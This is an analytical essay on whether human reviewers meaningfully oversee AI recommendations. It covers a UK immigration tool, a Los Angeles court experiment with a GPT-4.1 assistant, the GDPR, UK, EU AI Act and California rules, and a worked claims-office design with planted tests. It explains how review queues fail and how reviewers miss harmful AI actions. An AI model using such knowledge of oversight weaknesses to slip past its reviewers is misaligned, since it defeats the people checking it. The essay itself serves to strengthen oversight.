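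The explanation may take only a few minutes, but that is enough to change which recommendations get through. Take an official who has read a file and puts the chance that the recommendation is wrong at q. Say she considers a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection equally bad and would spend ten minutes of work to avoid either. If both answers are equally easy, she should reject whenever q is above 50%. Now add four minutes to write an explanation for each rejection. She will reject only if

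10 × q > 10 × (1 − q) + 4

which means that q has to be above 70%. She now accepts every recommendation that she thinks is between 50% and 70% likely to be wrong. She isn't lazy or biased in this example, and she has read every file. The minutes are invented, but any extra cost on one side moves the threshold the same way, and the less she cares about the outcome, the further it moves.

The extra work of rejecting a file also affects whether she reads it at all. Suppose reading a file takes three minutes, rejecting it takes another four, and accepting it takes seconds. An official who reads everything and rejects a quarter of the recommendations averages four minutes a file and gets through 90 in a six-hour day. A colleague who reads everything but accepts it all gets through 120, and one who accepts files unread could get through that many in a morning. A manager with a backlog will notice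 the difference in output long before any difference in quality.

Requiring officials to explain rejections helps the people who maintain the rules find where those rules go wrong, and discourages officials from rejecting cases that look difficult. But if acceptances need no explanation, a supervisor can review officials' reasoning only for rejections. A short menu of reasons, such as "wrong person" or "case already closed", would make rejection easier. Requiring a sentence for acceptances as well would make the effort equal, though after a week officials would probably write only "agreed" in most cases.

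The rule about changing answers is harder to defend because it leaves less time to correct an acceptance, the answer that moves an immigration action forward. Perhaps the window closes sooner because the next step has already begun, which would be understandable, but the mistake more likely to harm someone is still the harder one to undo. Such mistakes are plausible, as Privacy International points to thousands of cases in which Home Office records had the wrong name, photograph or immigration status.

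### The Home Office's answer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, quotes the Home Office as telling it that IPIC "provides recommendations only", uses no profiling and is not an automated decision-making tool. The Home Office also says that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for how many to accept or reject.

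The Home Office's statement that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections is somewhat reassuring, because a quota for acceptances would be much worse than a text box. But the official in the example had no quota and still accepted recommendations she believed were probably wrong. The statement also doesn't rule out targets for the number of cases handled, which would add to the pressure. Privacy International says officials face "punishing targets and casework backlogs".

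Privacy International describes the incentives for officials to rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations and asks what would stop them, but it doesn't show that they do so. An acceptance rate would help a little in finding out whether they do, and a second look at a sample of accepted cases would help much more, but the group's account includes neither. Accepting may also be less final than it sounds, since the Home Office describes a recommendation as a next action "to be considered". A careless acceptance wastes time and causes worry if a second official later reviews the case properly, but it could do much more harm if that official assumes the first one checked.

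The public has learned little more about the rules since. In *Home Office*, a decision dated November 11, 2024, the ICO agreed that the ministry could withhold parts of IPIC's business rules to protect immigration controls. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes a further complaint to the ICO, filed on August 18, 2025, about IPIC and a second tool that reviews electronic tagging. According to Computer Weekly, the group argues in its 94-page submission that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

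### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the company that sued, made without hearing the defendant's side. In debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond. Court staff review as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments a year and spend about four minutes on each. The average file has about 55 pages, so reading all of it in that time would leave less than five seconds a page.

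To check how well the court was doing, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first had law students re-examine 188 cases in which it had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts. In 4% of the cases, a serious defect should have prevented the judgment altogether, for instance because the company had sued too late. In 10%, a different fault should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. The court had granted all 92 randomly sampled requests, including six with a defect serious enough to refuse them.

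The researchers then worked with judges and court attorneys to build an assistant that splits the review into seven legal requirements. Each has smaller parts, and a case fails the requirement if it fails any part. For the time limit, the company must state the date of the last payment, support it with sworn evidence, and have sued within four years of it. The software handles each part in the same way:

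1. It converts the scanned file to text and retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to matter.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the quotes and tables needed to judge the point.
3. Ordinary software searches for each quote in the original file and throws away any that it can't find.
4. The model uses the remaining quotes to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and numbered citations.
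5. The reviewer reads the quotes, opens the original page if she wants to, and chooses "satisfied" or "not satisfied" herself.

The third step prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the model can still choose a real quote that is irrelevant or miss the page that contradicts the quote.

### The comparison with and without the tool

Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Both groups had the same case files and checklist of requirements. Each student had 12 cases and at most ten minutes for each. When time ran out, the website saved the answers and marked anything unfinished as "satisfied".

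That last rule resembles a timeout that approves anything unreviewed. It was convenient for the experiment, but a court that adopted it would rule against absent defendants because staff hadn't reviewed their files in time. The rule could also distort the comparison, since defects that slow reviewers never reached would count as approved. This effect is probably small, because the average times suggest that most students finished. Students without the assistant took about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes for all seven, while those with it took about 37 seconds, or a little over four minutes.

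The assistant cut reviewing time by 25.9%. Average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. The students' confidence rose by 2.2 points on a scale of 100, which could easily be chance. This is encouraging, because a tool that made people much more confident than accurate would be dangerous in a court.

The gains varied by requirement:

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
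|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |

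Only the first three improvements in accuracy were statistically significant. All three were on tasks that require searching many pages for a particular fact, which takes much longer than confirming the fact once somebody has pointed to it. The students' accuracy barely improved when checking whether the amounts matched, because they already knew which two documents to compare.

Accuracy reflects both wrong rejections and wrong approvals, and much of the improvement came from fewer wrong rejections. The unsafe approval rate matters more to the absent defendant. In each group, 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have stopped the judgment. Students alone missed three of these and students with the assistant missed two, which is not evidence of a difference. Eighteen reviews in each group involved an excessive amount, of which students alone missed seven and students with the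 assistant missed one. That gap is large, but it is based on a small number of reviews.

(The 204 reviews per group are only about half of what 66 students with 12 cases each would produce, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

### When the assistant was wrong

For several requirements, students with the assistant accepted some wrong recommendations on cases that unaided students had judged correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and Worledge and colleagues found that following good recommendations helped more than following bad ones hurt.

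By a rough count from the table, the students alone got about 165 of the 1,428 judgments across the seven requirements wrong, the assistant alone about 104, and the students with the assistant about 90. If the students caught more than half of the assistant's 104 mistakes, fewer than 52 of their 90 errors came from following it. The other 40 or so must be cases where a student overruled the assistant when it was right. Human review corrected many errors but introduced quite a few others, so it got only about 14 more judgments right than the assistant did alone.

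That is a small gain for four minutes of a person's time on each case, if accuracy is the only reason for having the person there. The person and the software together did slightly worse than the software alone at judging whether the amounts matched. But the students were new to the work, and experienced court attorneys might overrule the assistant more wisely. They might also trust it more after several months of good recommendations, which a four-hour session is too short to test. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

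The experiment doesn't show whether the citations themselves improved accuracy, because no group received the recommendations without the quotes. A bare "satisfied" might have helped nearly as much. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers when given evidence they could verify, and more when given free-form explanations, so including citations is still a sensible choice.

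### The three queues compared

| | PxDx | IPIC | Default-judgment experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | About 50 at a time, by one former doctor's account | A ranked list; unclear whether officials can accept several at once | One case, in seven requirements |
| Effort to disagree | Unclear; presumably the director must take the claim out of the batch | A written explanation, with none needed to agree | One click, the same as agreeing |
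| Evidence beside the decision | Disputed: codes, coverage policy and basic details, or no real review at all | Unclear | Quotes from the file, linked to the page |
| Later check on approvals | Appeals by patients | No known routine check | Comparison with the researchers' own answers |

The experiment shows only that adding an assistant with citations helped people who already had decent working conditions, including more than twice the time that court staff get. Both groups had small batches and equal effort, so the last column isn't evidence that those conditions produce good decisions.

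Only the court study can show whether software made human decisions better or worse, because it included people doing the same work without the software and had an independent answer for every file. ProPublica's documents show how many denials the doctors signed, but not how many were wrong. Privacy International's disclosures cover only what officials are asked to do on screen, not what they actually do. Neither source has a comparison group, so nobody can tell what would have happened otherwise. For many of the claims on the PxDx list, the alternative was payment with no review at all.

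The person affected by a decision, who is absent when it is approved, is also a poor safeguard against wrong approvals. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. On 300,000 denials, that would be 15,000 appeals, leaving 285,000 decisions that nobody looked at again. The patients who appeal aren't a random sample. Van Terheyden, for example, was a doctor who knew his test was justified and persisted for months. In Los Angeles, 94% of defendants in debt cases never respond. Privacy International says that people in the immigration system don't learn that IPIC exists, so they can't appeal against its recommendation.

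Re-examining a random sample of approved cases, as the researchers did in Los Angeles, doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Their reviewers spent an average of 14.1 minutes per case. At that rate, one person could check 200 approvals in 47 hours. By ProPublica's figures, Cigna's doctors spent more than twice that long on all 300,000 denials.

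## What the law counts as a meaningful human review

The Home Office says an official considers every IPIC recommendation, and Cigna says its doctors looked at the claims they denied through PxDx. These statements matter legally because European law places extra duties on companies that make important decisions about people without real human involvement. California also bars health insurers from leaving it to software to decide that care is medically unnecessary.

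In an invented example that shows what different laws require of a human approver, an online lender's AI system scores loan applications and proposes refusals, and a handler called Priya approves 400 refusals a day. She works six hours, so she has an average of 54 seconds for each, which is longer than volunteers in the consent-ledger experiment typically took when they had a full log to read. But her screen has only a "confirm" button, so if she thinks a refusal is wrong, she can't change it, hold it or send it to anyone else.

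### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging someone's behaviour by automated processing alone.

The GDPR lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect, so the lender's case depends on whether Priya's click counts as human involvement. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token review doesn't count. Because Priya can't affect the outcome, the refusals are almost certainly "solely automated", even if she reads every application in full.

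Article 22 still allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. It therefore needs someone available afterwards who has the power to change a refusal. Priya can't fill that role, so the lender gets no legal benefit from the job it pays her to do.

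The lender also has to tell applicants how the system reached its decision. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this means explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to submit that claim to an authority or a court. A letter saying that "our lending team reviewed your application" would hide how the system reached its decision, which is the main thing the applicant needs to know.

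Now suppose that the score comes from an outside credit bureau. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau could say that it only calculates the score, the lender could say that a person decides, and the applicant would struggle to hold either to Article 22. Under the ruling, Article 22 applies to the bureau too, even if Priya reviews each application, as long as she has to follow the score. If she could overrule the score and did so for one application in five, the bureau would have a better argument that Article 22 doesn't apply to it. If she did so for only one in 50, the outcome would be much harder to predict.

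Breaking Article 22 can be expensive. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently deactivated those whose reviews stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber was also fined for telling drivers too little about the process. Uber has appealed, and Biçer (2026), in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*, reports the company's statement that people now take part in these decisions. The Dutch authority found that Uber's decisions were fully automated, so the case doesn't settle whether a click like Priya's counts as meaningful review. But if Uber's new reviewers had only a "confirm" button, the company would probably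 still be breaking the rule.

### The UK's five criteria

The UK inherited Article 22 and later rewrote it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 5, 2026, the Act has allowed most solely automated decisions if the organisation adds safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Among other things, organisations must tell people about the decision and give them a way to contest it before a human (Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026). Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

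The Act also defines the key term. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists five things that make involvement meaningful:

| The reviewer should | Does Priya? |
|---|---|
| Assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome | No; she sees it in time but can't affect it |
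| Be able to influence the outcome | No |
| Have the discretion and authority to alter the decision | No |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Possibly |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | Possibly; 54 seconds may be enough for a short application |

More training or more time would not help Priya with the first three. The ICO's example of a real review is a manager who gets an automatic alert that an employee keeps arriving late, looks at the data and decides for herself whether to issue a warning. People who designed the system or who only type in the data don't count as reviewers. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, so a good appeals process is a safeguard but doesn't make the original refusal a human decision.

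The draft says reviewers should meet these criteria for every decision, and that occasional spot checks are not enough. Suppose the lender gave Priya full power over the 40 most doubtful refusals each day and sent the other 360 without review. The 40 could count as human decisions, but the 360 would be automated. This requirement seems to discourage offices from sending reviewers fewer requests, although smaller queues probably get better reviews.

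The lender can largely resolve the conflict by telling the 360 applicants that their decisions are automated and offering each of them a review by someone with authority. Priya can then spend nine minutes on each of the other 40. This would probably protect applicants better than having her click through all 400. A lender in the EU could do this only if one of the three exceptions applied.

All of this could still change. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on May 29, 2026, and the regulator expected to publish the final version that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Courts would have to take a statutory code into account, but Mondaq doesn't expect one to take effect before 2027.

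The ICO's other recent statements agree with the draft. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* reports the ICO's view that a decision with some human involvement can still fall under the rules. The ICO also expects approval thresholds for AI agents to be proportionate to what an agent could do with personal data, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

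### The EU AI Act

Data protection law covers how an organisation made a particular decision. The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover how a company builds and staffs an AI system, and they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes credit assessment, so the rules probably apply to the lender's system.

Article 14 covers the system's design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

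- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

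If the lender bought software that can reverse a refusal and then hid that function from Priya, the vendor may have met its duty under Article 14, but the lender has given her no authority. If the software can't reverse refusals, the vendor may also have failed in its duty.

The lender could reply that its human oversight comes from someone other than Priya, perhaps a supervisor who watches the overall pattern of refusals, can reverse any of them and can switch the system off. That might well be enough for the AI Act, because neither article requires a person to approve each refusal, and Article 14 asks only for what is "appropriate and proportionate". The Act does require a check on every case when a system identifies people by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as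 policing and border control. A lender could therefore satisfy the AI Act through its supervisor and still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

The duty on automation bias is the weakest of the five. A vendor could arguably meet it with a page in the manual, which would do little to prevent the bias. The power to reverse a decision is easier to verify and helps the applicant more.

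None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for systems like the lender's from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use before the start date only in limited circumstances. The lender can't treat the delay as a reason to wait, because Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

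### California's rule on refusing care

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) applies to health coverage, not loans, so suppose that Priya's 400 refusals concern requests for medical treatment. Under this law, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may deny or modify a request on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. If Priya has no licence, the queue is unlawful regardless of how her screen is designed.

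The California State Assembly's *SB 1120*, an analysis written for legislators, describes that part of the law as existing law, so it predates the bill. The bill applied the principle to software from January 1, 2025. Insurers may use AI tools to review requests, but a qualified professional has to make the decision, according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*. Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised* adds that this person must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records, and that a denial can't rest solely on what the software determined.

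Suppose Priya is a doctor. She still can't change anything, so the software is making the decision. If the insurer lets her reverse refusals, time becomes the problem, because 54 seconds may be enough to review a loan form but not a patient's history. California's rule is stricter than the European ones on this point, since it specifies evidence the reviewer must have looked at. A medical licence alone does little to guarantee a meaningful review, as the directors who signed PxDx denials were doctors too.

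Other American rules are newer but cover different decisions. Rijo reports that California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions that apply from January 1, 2027. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) names Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana as states strengthening their rules for AI in public bodies, with measures such as lists of systems in use, impact assessments and human review duties. Those four states' rules are for government, so they wouldn't help Priya's applicants or patients.

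### Records that help show a real review

The ICO's draft tells organisations to keep a record of how a person took part in each decision. Many have little to offer. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that teams asked about Article 26 tend to point to an organisational chart, which shows who reports to whom but not what anyone can change. Four kinds of record would be more useful, though each has a gap:

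| Record | What it helps show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Times when the request opened and the answer came | The handler had time to read | Whether she was reading or making tea |
| Evidence opened, with a copy of what the screen showed | She could have found the fault | Whether she understood it |
| Changes made, and whether they lasted | Her disagreement affects results | Whether she changed the right decisions |
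| Authority, as her written role and her actual permissions in the software | She could refuse | Whether her manager discouraged it |

For Priya, the last two records matter most. At 400 a day, she confirms about 100,000 refusals in a working year. If 2% of them are wrong, a perfect reviewer with full authority would reverse 2,000. If her log showed no reversals, that would strongly suggest she had no power to reverse refusals or never used it. Even 2,000 logged reversals could be misleading if a supervisor quietly restored most of the refusals afterwards, so the log also has to include the final result of each case.

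Article 26, as enacted in 2024, requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. Those logs may record what the software did but not what Priya did, so the lender would need to check that they cover both.

The two European laws and the ICO's draft set no minimum review time or reversal rate. A handler could easily fake either by leaving a request open for a minute or reversing a few at random. None of the four records shows that Priya was paying attention. Showing that requires planting tests in the queue.

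### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that a legal duty to involve a person can make things worse. People are often bad at catching software's mistakes, so the duty doesn't provide the intended protection, but it makes a weak system look safe enough to adopt. The lender's board might reject unproven software that would refuse 100,000 people a year, but readily approve it once told that Priya confirms every refusal.

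Spatola's research gives the objection some support. In his experiments, people relied increasingly on tools that simply gave them the answer, and they were worse at noticing even obvious errors when those tools later went wrong. A review that works well in its first week may therefore stop working even if the software stays the same.

Green would instead put the main burden on the institution. It would have to justify using the system, evaluate it, and then submit it to democratic review and approval, according to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that applies his idea to the Act.

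An institution's review and a handler's review catch different mistakes. An evaluation of the whole system could show that it refuses too many people, but it wouldn't reveal that one applicant's file contains a stranger's debt. Somebody has to be able to correct that file. Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats human oversight as an extra protection against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met, so formally it doesn't excuse a weak system. Under the GDPR and UK law, a reviewer without power doesn't free the company from its duties, which removes much of the incentive to hire one.

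In practice, companies judge for themselves whether their reviews are meaningful until a regulator investigates. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO questioned more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight.

A stronger rule would make the company show, before it starts, that its own reviewers catch errors at the volume and with the screen they will have. The Los Angeles experiment comes close to this, although it used law students instead of court staff. Spatola recommends also testing whether people still notice failures after long exposure to the system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively". A regulator could read that as requiring such a test, but the article doesn't explicitly require one.

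## A worked design for a claims office

An invented motor-insurance office shows how these design choices fit together and how workload limits them. Every figure about the office is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Actions the AI system proposes each day | 600 (400 by email, 120 from phone calls, 80 by chat) |
| Harmful actions among them | 12, a base rate of 2% |
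| Time for review | Four handlers, five hours each |
| Length of a proper review | Four minutes |

A harmful action is one the office would reject after a full review, such as paying a repair invoice twice, sending a payout to a fraudster's account or denying a valid claim.

### Why the handlers can't review everything

If every action waits for approval, each handler receives 30 requests an hour (600 ÷ 20 handler-hours) but can properly review only 15. At the end of the first day, 300 requests are left over. After a week there are 1,500, which is another week's work. The handlers could keep up by spending two minutes on each request instead of the four a proper review takes, and the manager would still see an empty queue every evening.

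Hiring four more people would bring capacity exactly level with arrivals, which still isn't enough. Requests arrive unevenly, and a handler can't use a quiet half-hour to review requests that haven't come yet. The textbook formula for a single handler shows how much slack the office needs:

average time in the queue and under review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Both rates are per hour, so the answer is in hours. (The earlier formula for callers on hold gave the wait alone. This one adds the review.) With a capacity of 15:

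| Requests per handler per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to an answer | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour | 3 hours |

Going from 12 requests an hour to 14 adds a sixth to the work and triples the time.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around four minutes, and that each handler works through a separate list in order. It also gives a long-run average, so a queue that starts the morning empty wouldn't reach the one-hour figure within a five-hour day. But overnight emails all join the queue at once, and 60 of them would occupy all four handlers for an hour. If the handlers take requests from one shared list, the 8-minute figure falls to a little over 4.

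The least realistic assumption is that handlers never speed up when the list grows. Real handlers do, often by reading less, so an office whose waiting times are much shorter than the formula predicts should find out why.

### Sending 150 requests instead of 600

Suppose standing rules send 150 of the 600 actions to a handler. These are large payments, changes of bank account, refusals and anything that admits fault for an accident. The other 450, mostly acknowledgements, appointments and small payments, go ahead without review. Each handler now gets 7.5 requests an hour, and customers wait 8 minutes on average.

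Suppose also that the 150 include 9 of the 12 harmful actions, and that handlers catch 70% of the harmful requests they see:

harmful actions stopped = 12 × 75% × 70% = 6.3

So the office stops about six a day. Handlers approve about three by mistake, and another three never reach them. The result depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Harmful actions that the rules select | Handlers catch 14% | 45% | 70% | 90% |
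|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 12 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 9 of 12 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 12 of 12 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 10.8 |

Anthropic's paid testers caught roughly 14% of dangerous commands, and volunteers given a short prompt in the consent-ledger experiment caught 45%. Volunteers who had the ledger caught 76%, so 70% is possible but optimistic. If handlers performed like Anthropic's testers, even perfect rules would stop fewer than two harmful actions a day.

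Reviewing only selected requests isn't automatically better than reviewing all of them. If handlers rushed through all 600 at two minutes each and still caught more than 52.5% of the harmful ones, they would stop more than the 6.3 stopped under selection. But they would also refuse more sound requests. At the ledger group's wrongful refusal rate of about 14%, the office would refuse 83 sound requests a day under full review and 20 under selection.

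### When more review stops less harm

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer addresses this choice directly. It covers reviewers who start to tire after 10, 25 or 50 requests:

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
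| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At all three capacities, sending everything is less safe than sending about two-thirds.

The pattern follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not from tests on people. One person also judged which actions were "dangerous". When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions as three different reviewers, the "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45. By Turan's own labels, two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, so an office where only 2% are dangerous can't copy the 64% figure.

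The claims office can still use the curve to see what its choice depends on. With a capacity of 25 requests a day, a handler who gets 150 requests has an average reliability of 44%, and one who gets 37 or 38 has 96%. Full review would then stop 5.3 harmful actions and selection 8.6. Both figures are optimistic, because Turan's reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh. Selection stops more harmful actions until capacity reaches about 83 requests a day. Beyond that, full review stops more, because tiredness makes handlers miss fewer harmful actions than the three that the rules leave out of review.

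Nobody knows whether a real claims handler's capacity is 25 or 100, or whether attention declines along a line like this. An office can get some idea by comparing how many faults its handlers catch early and late in the day.

### The three harmful actions that nobody sees

More careful review can't catch harmful actions among the 450 that skip review, so the office should protect against these mostly with fixed limits in the software. For instance, a payment may skip review only if it is under $500, goes to an account that has been on file for a month, and settles an invoice number that the office hasn't paid before. If the three harmful actions missed each day are all payments, they will cost less than $1,500 in total. Holding unreviewed payments until the evening also lets the office cancel one if a customer or handler notices a mistake.

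Payment limits don't stop wrong statements in emails, and someone has to examine a random sample to find out how much the office's rules miss. If the office checks 20 of the 450 each day, spending ten minutes on each, the sample will contain a harmful action only about once every seven or eight working days. It will therefore prevent almost no harm directly, but the office can use what it finds to correct the rules. For example, if the sample includes a $300 payment for a windscreen that the policy doesn't cover, the office can send all windscreen payments to a handler.

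An office that found no harmful actions in its first month of sample checks would still have no grounds to relax the rules. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* checks find no problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After a month of 400 clean checks, the rate of harmful actions could therefore be as high as 0.75%, or more than three a day.

### People miss what they rarely see

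Selection may have another benefit, because it raises the base rate in the queue from 2% to 6%, and people are more likely to miss targets that are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same effect in people who had just qualified to search luggage, so training doesn't remove it.

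Reading a claim is a different task from searching an image, and the approval experiments didn't show a consistent effect of the base rate. But the effect seen in image searches also appears in simulated office email, where cyberattacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of messages than when they were more common.

How rare each kind of fault is seems to matter, as well as the overall fault rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A claims handler who catches duplicate invoices every day may still miss a forged garage estimate that turns up twice a year.

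Several obvious remedies have failed in the laboratory, including forcing people to wait before they answer, showing half of the image at a time, and telling people in real time which areas they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven approaches tested by one team improved detection. That approach inserted bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also increased false alarms. "Approve" buttons that stay grey for 30 seconds are easy to build and make a queue look careful, but these results are a reason to doubt that they work.

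Giving people a chance to correct their last answer helps in easy searches, where many misses are slips of the finger. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that it made no difference in harder searches. The office may as well have an "undo" button, but it won't help a handler who believes the forged estimate.

### Planted tests at airports

Airport screeners rarely see real threats, so airports test them with fake ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes the system. During normal screening, the software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener then learns that it was a test. The airport records the share of these images that each screener detects. At many airports, screeners whose share falls below a minimum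 must retrain and pass an exam before they return to the job.

The test images are useful only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 such images from one European airport. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for closed bags. Screeners might recognize test images because they look odd, which would inflate the screeners' scores.

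At this airport, the inflation can't have been very large. Screeners detected 88% of the test images on average. Even if they caught all of the 34% that were unrealistic, they must have caught about 82% of the rest. But this calculation covers only the flaws that screeners reported, and we can't tell from it whether they detect real weapons as well.

Planted tests may also make people better at finding real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for rare letters among similar ones. Mixing in tests raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another. False alarms stayed very rare. When the tests never included one of the two target letters, detection of that letter didn't improve. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled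 the planted letter, but didn't lead people to inspect more of the display.

Chen and Howe got a less encouraging result when they compared two arrangements. In one, pairs of people both examined every image. In the other, single readers examined half as many images, plus enough planted targets to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the version with blurred discs that imitated tumours, planted targets increased both correct detections and false alarms. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial. Only 13 people worked under both arrangements as first readers, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

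The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the difference. A "T" is unmistakable once somebody looks at it, but a blurred disc leaves room for doubt, as do most claims. A claims office that plants tests should therefore expect its handlers to refuse more of the sound requests too.

Tests also made up a quarter of the items in the two letter experiments that showed those gains. To match that, the office would have to plant 50 tests a day among its 150 real requests, which would take more than three handler-hours. The four a day proposed below are mainly for measuring review, and any improvement in attention would be an extra benefit.

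### How the office would plant a test

1. A supervisor copies a closed claim and inserts one fault, for example a repair invoice dated before the accident. The rest of the file stays realistic, including the AI system's confident recommendation to pay.
2. The software adds the copy to the queue as an ordinary request, but disconnects it from payments, email and the customer's record. Approving it has no effect outside the test.
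3. The handler approves or refuses it.
4. The page immediately tells her that it was a test and shows her the fault. In the letter experiments, tests worked without feedback, but people did better with it.
5. The software records the result by type of fault, and the supervisor retires the file so that handlers don't learn to recognise it.

The office should tell its handlers in advance that it runs these tests. Chen and Howe told their participants about the tests because they believed nobody could deceive professional radiologists for long. Secret tests would also damage trust once somebody found out.

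If each handler gets one test a day, she has had 20 after four working weeks. Suppose that she caught 14, which is 70%. A standard formula for the 95% interval, with *p* the share caught, *n* the number of tests and *z* = 1.96, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

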